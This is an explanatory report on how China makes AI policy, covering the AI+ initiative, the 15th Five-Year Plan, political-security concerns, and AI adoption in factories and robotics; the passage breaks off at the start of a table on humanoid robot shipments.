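# China's AI priorities and how foreign governments read them

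## How does China make AI policy?

China's government has issued national plans for artificial intelligence (AI) since 2016, and foreign analysts disagree about their purpose. The main current programme is the AI+ initiative, which the State Council, China's cabinet, set out in August 2025 to put AI to use across the economy, public services and government. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, describes it as a roadmap for getting AI into factories, clinics and offices, with room for each region to adapt. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, finds that the same document also contains targets linked to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. Jamestown treats the two aims as compatible. In its account, breakthroughs give the state control over the technology, and widespread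 use brings commercial value and political legitimacy. Still, a foreign government that sees AI+ as industrial policy will respond differently from one that sees it as a bid for AGI. It therefore matters who writes these documents and how much authority each one has.

### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes a lot of compute, meaning the chips and data centres used to train and run AI. Compute is a weak point for China because, since October 2022, the United States has used export controls (government limits on selling or transferring specified technologies abroad) to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers.

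Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, explains that this matters inside China because no province could afford to train frontier models from scratch, but a province can cheaply build its own applications on top of a free one. Much of the foreign disagreement about China is over whether diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across an economy, is the goal or a stage on the way to AGI.

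### Who decides and who carries out

China has a Communist Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, with the Party above the state. Ministries and the State Council issue most of the documents, but, as Sheehan points out in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a mid-2026 guide to the bureaucracy, real political power lies with the Party. The Party exercises that power through direct reporting lines or through Party committees inside state bodies.

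The Politburo, the leadership body under General Secretary Xi Jinping, is at the top and sets priorities in very general language at its regular meetings. In July 2026, it called on officials to "deeply implement the AI Plus Initiative" and to improve AI governance, according to Xinhua's *CPC leadership sets out economic priorities for H2 of 2026* (2026). Both items appeared in a long list of economic tasks that also covered monetary policy, trade-in schemes for consumer goods and the unified national market.

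The Politburo also holds study sessions roughly every six weeks, each on a single subject. An outside expert usually lectures and Xi gives a speech. Only two sessions, in October 2018 and April 2025, had dealt with AI itself when Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026) records a third, in January 2026, on "future industries" more broadly. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk describes as many as three dress rehearsals and one lecturer who prepared for more than three months. By that account, a session broadcasts the leader's settled view and seldom introduces new policy. People outside the room get only a summary, since DigiChina's *Forum* notes that the fullest public account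 of the April 2025 session is a Xinhua report. Officials still act on the summary, and within days provincial leaders were publicly declaring their agreement with Xi's priorities, according to Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI*.

Party commissions sit between the Politburo and the ministries. The Asia Society calls the Central Science and Technology Commission the top institution for science and technology policy. Its chair, Ding Xuexiang, is also a vice premier and a member of the Politburo's inner Standing Committee. He still held both of those posts in October 2026, when he discussed AI with a group of foreign executives and academics (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members*, 2026). The Ministry of Science and Technology has served as the commission's office since 2023.

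The State Council, under Premier Li Qiang, turns political direction into national programmes. It issued both the AI plan of 2017 and the AI+ document of 2025. Three bodies below it do most of the remaining work:

- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, coordinates AI policy across ministries and leads the implementation of AI+.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial uses of AI and much of the technical work on standards and testing.
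- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, writes and enforces most of the binding rules. It answers to a separate Party commission, whose chair is Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi.

China's leadership never announced the NDRC's coordinating role, and Sheehan could not confirm how it works in practice. The best public indication of the role is the order in which agencies sign regulations, which is one measure of their influence in the Chinese system, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Since mid-2023, the NDRC has signed key AI rules second, directly after the CAC.

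Provinces and cities then write their own versions of national plans and compete with each other for companies, talent and data centres. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, sums up the division of labour with an official slogan: the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The state pays for power lines, computing hubs and university places, and firms decide which models to build. Much of the state's influence over firms comes through incentives. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the newest five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale points to a Finance Ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 per cent price advantage in government purchasing. The proposal gives firms that want public contracts a reason to switch to Chinese chips before they are ordered to.

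### How much weight each kind of text carries

Thousands of documents describe what China intends, and some carry far more authority than others. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington considers the report to the Party Congress, which meets every five years, arguably the most authoritative. The texts that come up most in arguments about AI rank roughly as follows.

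| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year plan | Party leadership and the national legislature | The priority of AI relative to other goals | How much money or effort any one line will receive |
| State Council opinions and plans | The cabinet | National goals and deadlines that lower governments must answer | Whether the goals are feasible, or what localities will do |
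| Ministry plans | One or more ministries | Specific tasks and measures | The top leadership's wider strategy |
| Leaders' speeches | Xi, the premier or another senior figure | The speaker's settled view and the phrases officials will copy | A budget, or anything the published summary leaves out |
| Party journals | The Party's editors and theorists | Approved doctrine and reasoning | A decision to act |
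| Signed newspaper articles | The author, or an institution behind a pen name | A line that someone is promoting or permitting | Agreement at the top |
| Company statements | Executives | What a firm wants, or wants investors to believe | State intent |

The order is approximate, especially for speeches. A speech by Xi assigns no tasks, but it carries more political weight than any ministry plan, and ministries cite it later. For example, MIIT's 2021 guidance on blockchain cited a 2019 Politburo study session. Newspaper articles also vary in authority. Some commentaries in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, appear under invented bylines such as Zhong Sheng, which informed readers recognize as representing an institution. An article under a professor's own name doesn't have that institutional backing.

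Even high-ranking documents can be vague. In *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, the political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang (2023) used software to classify 4,923 central directives from 1978 to 2017. She called a directive "grey" if it left open what officials might do, "black" if it clearly endorsed something and "red" if it clearly forbade something. Across all subjects, 34 per cent of directives were clear (black or red) and 23 per cent were grey, while most of the rest were routine administration. For new industries, which in her classification include AI, 59 per cent were grey. Among "opinions", the form the State Council later chose for AI+, 37 per cent were grey, making them the vaguest form in her data.

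Ang counts the verb "explore" as one marker of a grey directive, and planners used it for AGI, or general-purpose AI, in the 15th Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030. On her reading, such a verb allows officials and researchers to experiment without committing anyone to a result. Her data stop in 2017, before Xi's later terms, so they describe a drafting habit and cannot establish what any one sentence written in 2026 means.

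Some phrases do have a fixed meaning. RAND, a US research organisation, describes *tifa*, political formulas that Party media repeat word for word because leaders believe a paraphrase would change the judgement behind them. A formula gets its authority from the leader or body that launched it and the Party documents that carry it, not from how often a speaker repeats it in one speech. This is a reason for caution about arguments based on how often a plan mentions a term.

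Even a clear and authoritative promise may go unfulfilled. In *China watching in the 'New Era'*, a guide for foreign officials, Parton (2022) gives the example of a property tax that leaders had announced several times over a decade without visible progress. He advises readers to compare each text with its predecessor, since language that seems new may be ten years old, and to look for the passage on problems, which is usually more informative than the list of achievements.

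### From the 2017 plan to AI+

AI entered national policy as a minor item. It was the eleventh heading in "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme for moving ordinary business online, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. In May 2016 the NDRC, the CAC and the science and industry ministries issued a separate three-year AI plan, which CSET summarises as a strategy for the industry's early development.

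The State Council took charge of AI policy in July 2017 with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) shows three stages, each with a target for the size of the core AI industry. By 2020, Chinese AI was to keep pace with the most advanced countries, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. By 2025, some technologies were to lead the world, and the industry was to be worth more than 400 billion yuan. By 2030, China was to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", with an industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan gives international competition and national defence as reasons, along with an ageing population, better public services and early warning of threats to social stability.

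The plan's translators read it in different ways in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers argued that it was closer to a wish list than a moonshot, which has one clear objective. He thought some passages were there only to placate parts of the bureaucracy. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster thought it reflected a science ministry's effort to stay relevant as it lost influence. Elsa Kania put more weight on rivalry and judged that China might surpass the United States. All of them expected substantial funding to follow.

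Ministries and local governments then filled in the details. MIIT published an action plan through 2020 with concrete metrics, available in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), and cities offered subsidies and built research parks. Chinese start-ups' share of the world's equity investment in AI rose from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. The national plan came out only in July 2017, so it cannot explain the whole increase.

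From 2020, policy put more emphasis on control. The leadership believed that China had largely caught up in AI, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021. Regulators fined or investigated the largest technology companies, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) wrote rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

When the US company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first major American chip controls, Chinese leaders saw that their companies were behind. China's economic growth also fell to 3.1 per cent that year. In April 2023, a Politburo meeting first took up *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The same month, the CAC proposed rules for chatbots that were close to impossible to meet, because developers would have had to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data. Scholars and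 companies objected, and the July 2023 version was considerably softer. The NDRC gained its coordinating role around the same time.

Premier Li Qiang introduced AI+ in the March 2024 government work report, the cabinet's annual statement of priorities to the legislature, though the Carnegie Endowment dates the launch to an economic conference later that year. In July 2025, Carnegie was still calling AI+ a "policy meme" because no document yet divided the work among ministries. The State Council published such a document in August 2025.

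### Intent and capability

The 2017 plan covers both China's intent, meaning what the government wants and is prepared to pay for, and its capability, meaning what its companies, laboratories and factories can do. It acknowledges that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, shortly before setting the goal of world leadership by 2030.

Analysts often mistake evidence of China's AI capability for evidence of the state's intent. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model close to the best American systems of the time. The release was strong evidence of capability but showed little about state intent, since China's leaders, according to the Carnegie Endowment, seemed surprised by their own developers' success.

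China may have ambitious aims for AI even if its policy measures are modest. In the 2026 DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains the current plan's measures to pool computing power and fill idle data centres as a response to American chip controls. A government might adopt those measures because it wanted AGI but could not buy enough chips, or because it only wanted cheap AI for its factories.

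China's aims can also change as its AI capability grows. Carnegie Endowment finds a cycle in Chinese AI policy since 2017, in which leaders loosen control when they think the country is behind and tighten it when they feel strong. The pattern rests on only a few policy shifts, but if it holds, a plan written when leaders think China is behind is a poor guide to what they will want after a breakthrough. Budgets, chip allocations and appointments are better evidence of intent than the wording of plans, because they require the government to give something up.

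## What do the national plans ask AI to do?

The national plans call for AI to raise output in existing industries, fill gaps in public services and help officials govern. They also call for Chinese companies to build more of the underlying technology at home. Xi Jinping paired these aims, application and self-reliance, at a Politburo study session in April 2025. The State Council's AI+ opinions of August 2025 deal mostly with application. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 covers both aims and shows where AI stands among the country's other priorities.

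### The April 2025 study session

The session took place on 25 April 2025 and included a lecture by Zheng Nanning, a computer vision specialist at Xi'an Jiaotong University. In CSET's translation of the official summary's title, self-reliance comes before application.

To make China more self-reliant, Xi told officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and foundational software, meaning the operating systems, programming tools and other products that applications run on. He wanted these to form a system that China controls. He said China was well placed to apply AI because it has plentiful data, a broad industrial base, a huge market and many settings in which to use the technology. He also listed supporting policies, including taxation, government purchasing and AI education at every level of schooling.

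Some of Xi's language is competitive. He spoke of winning "superiority in the field of AI" and told officials to "face disparities head-on", which amounts to admitting that China was behind in places. However, ChinaTalk's anonymous contributor found that application was much more prominent in the 2025 summary than in the one from the 2018 session. Xi had used similar phrases about needs and problems in 2018, but in 2025 application appeared in the title and the opening paragraph. The contributor takes this to mean more effort on spreading existing technology, and argues that it rules out a single technological goal for China's AI policy. But Xi also asked for national planning of computing power, and the contributor concedes that a push for general intelligence would probably involve the same kind of mobilisation.

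Self-reliance and application can conflict. Chinese AI chips are weaker than the best American ones, so a company that switches to them early may offer its customers less capable AI. *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary by Arcesati for the Berlin research institute MERICS, describes a compromise in which the government allows some foreign chips for advanced tasks while Huawei and other domestic suppliers catch up.

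### The AI+ opinions

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) went out to every province and ministry in August 2025. It names six areas in which they should put AI to use:

- In science and technology, AI should speed up major discoveries and help turn results into products. The State Council even wants new AI-based methods in philosophy and the social sciences.
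- In industry, AI should enter design, testing, production and services, as well as crop breeding and farm machinery. Officials should also encourage "AI-native" firms, which build their whole business around AI.
- In consumption, companies should develop AI phones, cars, home devices and robots, along with assistants and companionship apps.
- In people's livelihoods, AI should support teaching, medical diagnosis, elder care and childcare, and take on work in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill.
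- In governance, it should handle official paperwork, monitor workplaces and the environment, and give early warning of disasters and threats to public security.
- In global cooperation, China should share open-source AI and help developing countries build their own capacity, with the United Nations as the main forum for setting rules.

The opinions then list eight kinds of support: models, data, computing power, conditions for developing applications, open-source communities, skilled people, policy and regulation, and security. Some of this support goes well beyond using existing AI. The State Council wants research on new model architectures and more efficient training, better AI chips, and faster progress on very large computing clusters. It also makes more modest requests, such as asking universities to consider giving students course credit for contributions to open-source projects.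 It promises more public money and "patient capital", meaning investment that can wait years for a return, but gives no sum.

Only two of the targets are numerical. The penetration rate of new smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) should exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The State Council doesn't define the penetration rate, so how hard it is to reach 90 per cent depends on what officials decide to count. The "intelligent economy" should also be a major source of growth by 2030, and by 2035 China should have fully entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and smart society".

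Foreign readers can easily read too much into these targets. The 90 per cent figure in the opinions applies to devices and agents, but *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026), an article for the US news site Axios, describes the goal as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Depending on how officials count, China might reach the target largely through sales of AI phones and computers, even if many factories still made little use of AI. Arcesati reads the numbers as signals to officials and firms about where to direct their efforts, and finds more detailed instructions in provincial and sectoral plans.

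### AI in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The five-year plan, which EUCLERA translated into English as *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, has 62 chapters on subjects from grain production to Hong Kong. Most of its AI policy is in three chapters on "Digital China", which also make AI+ part of the plan.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). VandeHei also gives 52 but calls it a fivefold increase, while Chorzempa's figures make it almost ninefold. The previous plan came out before ChatGPT, so some increase was likely whatever strategy China's leaders chose. AI's position in each part of the plan is more informative than the number of mentions.

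| Part of the plan | What else planners put there | Position of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Headline indicators | 20 measures, including grain capacity, air quality and research spending | No indicator of its own |
| Industries of the future | Quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion power, brain-computer interfaces, 6G | Only embodied AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world, chiefly through robots |
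| Core technologies that call for extraordinary measures | Chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials, biomanufacturing | Not on the list, though it depends on chips and software |
| Strategic frontiers of research | Quantum technology, biotechnology, new energy | First on the list |
| Digital China | Computing power, algorithms, data, digital government | The main subject |

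Eight of the 20 headline indicators are binding. They cover schooling, carbon emissions, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy production. The indicator closest to AI is "anticipatory" rather than binding. It is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which planners expect to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 per cent by 2030.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" (EUCLERA translates the phrase as "unconventional measures") for a list of technologies that China considers strategically critical or in which its supply chains are weak. Neither AI nor quantum technology is on that list, but MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents the measures as support for China's bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. The Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026),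 a briefing for US legislators, is closer to the text in connecting the measures to reducing reliance on foreign technology. The measures do support AI, because more and better domestic chips would help Chinese AI developers, but planners would have reason to take them even if they had no interest in advanced AI.

The same briefing sorts the plan's industrial priorities into 14 groups, and AI is one of them, alongside agriculture, shipping and medicine. Its AI examples are mostly physical, such as robots, drones, vehicles and machinery. In DigiChina's forum, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that AI is now "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation" and no longer one priority sector among many. The Digital China chapters support his view, since planners there want AI in every part of the economy, but the list of indicators does not, because it includes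 no AI result that officials must deliver.

On computing power, planners want national clusters of data centres, a system for monitoring and assigning capacity across the country, more clean electricity for computing, and lower costs for small firms. Local governments may buy or lease computing services instead of building their own data centres. The plan promises only feasibility studies for the largest clusters, which frontier developers need most.

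Kendra Schaefer, writing in the DigiChina forum, links these measures to American chip controls. She notes that local officials built data centres to meet their own targets, often with little regard for demand or power supply. She also cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that puts Chinese organisations' use of shared cloud services at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the United States. As a result, many small data centres compete for the same scarce chips. In her view, the state can do little more to speed up chip research, but it can get more use out of existing chips.

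Chorzempa notes the plan's military metaphors, such as storming "heavily fortified positions", and finds that it strongly resembles the US government's AI plan. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to develop and spread it faster. The main difference he sees is that Washington wants to remove obstacles for companies, while Beijing wants the state to organise chips, computing and data.

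### The domestic problems behind the plans

In the opening chapter of the five-year plan, planners acknowledge weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, a changing population and heavy local government debts. They expect AI to help with several of these problems, though it could make some of them worse.

Ageing is the clearest motive. China's population has fallen for four years in a row, and the country has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people, according to VandeHei. The plan calls for robots and other embodied AI in industries short of workers, and the AI+ opinions add care and companionship for older people. Planners also want nursing beds to make up 73 per cent of all beds in homes for the elderly by 2030, up from 68 per cent.

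Youth unemployment is harder to reconcile with the programme. VandeHei puts the rate at 19 per cent in September 2026. A shortage of care workers and machine operators does little for graduates looking for office jobs, and AI can now do office work. The State Council responds with AI training, support for people starting businesses, and a plan to steer innovation towards fields that create many jobs. It also wants to use AI to assess risks to employment. The five-year plan aims to keep overall urban unemployment below 5.5 per cent, but planners don't estimate how many jobs AI will create or remove.

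The plans try to address weak demand with new products, such as AI phones, smart homes and robots. The Congressional Research Service is sceptical of the wider approach of trying to create demand by increasing supply. It argues that this has already worsened China's industrial overcapacity and dependence on exports. AI that makes factories more productive could add to the problem unless household incomes rise too. The plans also include measures to raise incomes directly, such as a higher minimum wage and better social insurance, but these have little to do with AI.

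About a third of China's people live outside its towns and cities, based on the plan's urbanisation rate of 67.9 per cent. VandeHei lists poverty outside the major cities and five years of trouble in the housing market among the country's main weaknesses. Planners want AI to help diagnose patients in local clinics, where specialists are scarce, and to spread good teaching more evenly. They also want smarter farm machinery, including machines that can work on hills and mountains. All of this depends on local governments that are often short of money.

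These problems give China's leaders strong reasons to want cheap, widely used AI, whatever they think about AGI. The problems don't show how much the leaders expect AI to achieve, and two well-informed readers disagree about this.

### Caution or hype?

Arcesati, writing shortly before the legislature adopted the plan, expected Beijing to "bet big". She writes that the Party under Xi treats AI as a cure for almost everything, from an ageing population and weak consumption to crime, protests and climate change. She doubts it will work as well as officials hope, because rapid automation could disrupt the labour market, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and government agencies and state-owned firms are often slow to change.

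In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a column for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, the equity analyst Chen (2026) instead finds the tone of the finished plan "remarkably subdued". Chen is surprised because Chinese companies were doing so well. In March 2026, they had built seven of the 28 highest-scoring language models on one widely used index. Caixin's AI-generated summary of the column attributes the government's caution to worry about jobs. According to the summary, 42 per cent of Chinese undergraduates study science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and are therefore highly exposed to automation. The summary also describes state money as favouring industrial uses over advanced research, so AI companies have to keep costs down and look for revenue.

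Arcesati and Chen are largely judging different things. Arcesati focuses on how many problems officials expect AI to solve, and the AI+ opinions support her view, with uses for AI in everything from farming to friendship. Chen focuses on support for the most advanced models, where the plan is restrained, with its feasibility studies and call for "prudent" use of large models in government. The bet is therefore broad, but much of it is on using AI and comparatively little on any particular breakthrough. Arcesati suggests judging the result by productivity per worker in each industry, which would be more informative than counting robots. The plan has an indicator for labour productivity, which should grow faster than GDP, but that national figure can't show how much of any gain came from AI.

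### Political security

China's leaders also want AI to protect Party rule, and they worry that AI could undermine it. This concern shapes policy even where there is no economic benefit.

Regulators can be quite tolerant of commercial risks. In DigiChina's forum, Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, points to the plan's interest in "trigger-based regulation", in which officials let a technology develop and step in once specific harms appear. She thinks officials have taken a similar approach to generative AI. Political content is the main exception. Under the Cyberspace Administration's rules of July 2023, chatbot providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. Services offered to the public that could influence opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their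 algorithms with the regulator.

The newer plans keep this system. The State Council wants to "optimize" assessment and filing, which could mean making them faster as well as stricter. The five-year plan calls for stronger algorithm registration, stronger security assessment and a crackdown on deepfakes. Mei Danowski of the consultancy Natto Thoughts notes that it also continues the "Qinglang" (clean and bright) campaigns, which since 2016 have targeted online misinformation, abuse and other content that regulators dislike.

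AI is also meant to make control more efficient. The AI+ opinions call for better identification of online information, quicker handling of risks and early warning for the police. Weber (2025) argues in *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* that AI surveillance can reduce the Party's need for human police officers but cannot make such a large population predictable. He writes that people remain inventive, especially when official blunders cause economic or personal distress. If he is right, surveillance can't replace progress on jobs and incomes.

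The most detailed recent statement of the leadership's fears is an essay that State Security Minister Chen Yixin published on 13 September 2026 in the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that he put "public-opinion wars" and "cognitive warfare" by hostile forces at the top of his list. He meant deepfakes, AI-generated text and automated accounts that spread political rumours and deepen social divisions.

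China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports several other worries. AI makes it easier to find flaws in computer systems and attack critical infrastructure, and foreign intelligence agencies can use it to collect sensitive data. Some Chinese users also enter confidential material into foreign AI products, which sends it abroad. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June 2026, which adds to the concern. Chen Yixin asked for a national platform to monitor AI risks, stronger security reviews and faster work on AI laws. He also wanted more research on chips and basic software, which makes self-reliance a security measure as well as an economic one.

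In *2026*, Cowhig's (2026) translation of the essay's opening, the minister repeats Xi's April 2025 formula almost unchanged, pairing self-reliance with application. He calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", and does not ask for a slowdown. He also calls AI the main arena of global technological competition, which supports the foreign view of China as a determined rival, though he doesn't define what winning would mean.

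The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) observes that his essay, published just as American AI executives were warning that the technology was advancing too fast, does not mention human extinction. VandeHei concludes that the regime worries most about AI turning against the regime. The essay is good evidence for the priorities of the Ministry of State Security, whose job is to counter spies and subversion, but weaker evidence for those of the leadership as a whole. In April 2025 Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented" and asked for early warning and emergency response systems. The AI+ opinions mention opaque models, false output and biased algorithms.

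These concerns are harder to separate in translation because one Chinese word, *anquan*, covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm, as CSET's translators explain in a note to the State Council's opinions. When an English translation quotes a Chinese official promising "AI safety", the official may have meant protection from a malfunctioning model, a foreign hacker or a political rumour, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding passage.

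## How is AI being brought into factories?

The AI+ opinions of August 2025 called for AI in factory design, testing and production but did not explain how companies should do this. Eight government bodies issued guidance in January 2026 in MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). CSET, which translated the document, considers its two appendices unusually detailed for a national AI policy. One covers industries one by one, from steel and shipbuilding to porcelain glazes and tea roasting. The other is a guide for individual companies.

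### The "AI + Manufacturing" opinions

MIIT, the industry ministry, is the first signatory, followed by the Cyberspace Administration, the NDRC, the education and commerce ministries, the agency that supervises central state-owned companies, the market regulator and the National Data Administration.

The opinions set out 21 tasks. The first few concern what factories need before they can use AI: chips and computing power, models built for particular industries, and usable data. Others cover upgrading existing plants, new products such as AI-controlled machine tools, support for AI companies, technical standards, training, security and cooperation abroad. The opinions don't divide these tasks among the eight bodies. They call for state-owned companies and other large firms to go first and open their plants to large-scale trials.

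Most of the numerical goals have a deadline of 2027:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing, plus specialised models for every industrial sector
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical applications for other companies to copy
- 1,000 benchmark enterprises
- two or three globally influential companies with their own networks of suppliers and developers

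Officials can meet many of these goals by choosing or listing things. For example, they are to "select" the 1,000 benchmark enterprises, and the opinions don't require a company to show any minimum improvement. The opinions also set no numerical goals for output per worker or the share of faulty products. Funding is to come from existing budgets, a national AI investment fund, and local governments' "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", and the opinions announce no new sum.

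Research on more speculative kinds of AI gets one line, in a task about laboratories. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the country's focus on efficient models and physical products partly to policy and partly to Chinese companies' inability to match American spending on compute.

### From a camera to the production line

Visual inspection is one of the simpler uses of AI in a factory. Cameras photograph each part, and a model looks for scratches, bad joints or other faults. MIIT's guide for companies implies roughly this sequence:

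1. The company picks a problem and a way to measure success. For production work, MIIT suggests the share of products that pass inspection, the share of faults the system misses and the rate of false alarms.
2. Engineers fit cameras, sensors and small computers to older machines, which MIIT calls "dumb" equipment.
3. Staff collect images, clean them up and label the faults. A good factory makes few faulty parts, so examples can be scarce, and MIIT encourages companies to add synthetic data.
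4. Developers take a model that has already learned from other images and fine-tune it, meaning that they continue its training on the small set of labelled faults.
5. The training takes place in the cloud. A lighter version of the model then runs on a computer near the production line, where it can respond without delay.
6. The company tests the model in real production and connects it to the factory's other software. A fault warning can then reach the systems that schedule work or control machines.
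7. A team regularly checks accuracy, speed, cost and stability, and improves the model where it falls short.

MIIT advises companies to start using AI in business management and product design and to bring it into production in later phases. A manufacturer could therefore count as an AI user even if its production line has not changed.

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes a factory in Guangdong province that used AI to improve its quality inspection. The AI used data from high-definition cameras on a 5G network. The factory's equipment repair rate fell by 20 per cent, and it saved more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year. Luong says this kind of work needs only a small vision model, fine-tuned on images from the production line and running on local hardware.

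Luong doesn't say who measured the saving. The system's price and the factory's size are also missing, so readers can't work out whether the investment paid for itself. Repairs might also have fallen for other reasons, such as newer machinery. The case shows that the method can work, but it is weak evidence of how much a typical factory would gain.

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites the NDRC's claim that AI penetration in China's key industries has passed 80 per cent, and quotes an NDRC official on AI's "enormous potential" to improve efficiency. Neither the figure nor the official's remark shows that factories have become more productive. An independent study would have to compare factories that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and neither the NDRC's figure nor the Guangdong case does this.

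### The industrial data loop

Some analysts think factories could give China a growing advantage. Luong describes a loop in which companies adapt cheap open-weight models to their own work, and that work produces data that nobody could collect from the internet. The data improve specialised models and robots, which can then take on harder jobs and produce richer data.

There is strong evidence that AI models can be cheap and adaptable. By the end of 2025, developers had built more than 100,000 models from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, according to Luong. Adapting an existing model to a new task can take days, whereas building one from scratch takes months. Luong also cites Nvidia researchers who estimate that small models cost between a tenth and a thirtieth as much as frontier models.

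There is also reasonable evidence of deployment. China has an enormous manufacturing base, and some companies, such as the one in Guangdong, use AI on production lines. It is much less certain how many others do, because the official adoption rate doesn't separate production from office work.

The difficulties begin with the next step, turning factory work into useful training data. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, wrote in the *People's Daily* in April 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered" and had become a leading bottleneck for its models. Labelled data also seem to be in short supply, since the government has introduced policies to build up the labelling industry. The AI + Manufacturing opinions point to the same problem by setting a goal of 100 good datasets and calling for common formats.

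Ownership may be another obstacle. Since 2023, Chinese accounting rules have let companies record some data as assets on their balance sheets. This gives manufacturers a reason to collect data, but it may also make them less willing to share it with model developers or competitors.

Evidence is thinnest for the last step, in which data from one round of use improve the models for the next. The Guangdong case covers a single deployment. Luong doesn't follow any factory through repeated rounds or measure how much each round added. He writes only that such data "may compound" into an advantage.

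Specialists also disagree about how far the loop depends on advanced chips. Luong argues that small industrial models need little compute, so US chip controls do little to slow them. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an Asia Society account of Shanghai's main AI conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) are less confident about robots. They consider China's hardware advantage durable, but think software, training and dexterity, the areas most exposed to chip shortages, are holding robots back. Both views could be right, because spotting a scratch is a narrow task for a small model, while a robot that can pick up unfamiliar objects probably needs much more training.

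### Industrial robots

China leads the world in installing conventional factory robots, which are mostly mechanical arms that weld, assemble or move parts. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, counted 354,000 newly installed robots in China in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That was 20 per cent more than in 2024 and 59 per cent of the world total. Electronics companies installed 96,400 of them, carmakers 78,900 and the metal and machinery industry 78,700.

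Demand for robots was at a record high, but some industries installed fewer. Popa (2026), in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*, reports that installations fell by 37 per cent in food and drink and by 92 per cent in textiles. Chinese brands sold 195,000 robots at home, but their market share slipped from 57 to 55 per cent because foreign suppliers grew faster, a small setback for self-reliance.

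China's lead in factory robots is partly due to its size. IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports around 2 million robots at work in Chinese factories, about 4.5 times as many as in Japan. However, China has only 166 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, compared with 1,220 in South Korea and 449 in Germany, according to another IFR release (2026). By that measure, Chinese industry still has a lot of room to automate, and the IFR expects China's robot market to grow by 5 to 10 per cent a year through 2029.

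These figures are better evidence of automation than of AI. Many industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed, and the IFR's totals don't show how many use AI to see or plan.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots depend much more on AI, and the AI + Manufacturing opinions call for benchmark production lines for them. China makes nearly all of the world's humanoids, but estimates of the number differ by a factor of two. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares counts by two research firms, Counterpoint Research and Smart Analytics Global, with a higher count from a Chinese industry alliance. The highest count comes from a report by Zhang Feng, the head of a national industry group. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026), published by the state-run China Economic Net, covers that report.

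| Who counted | Whose shipments | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
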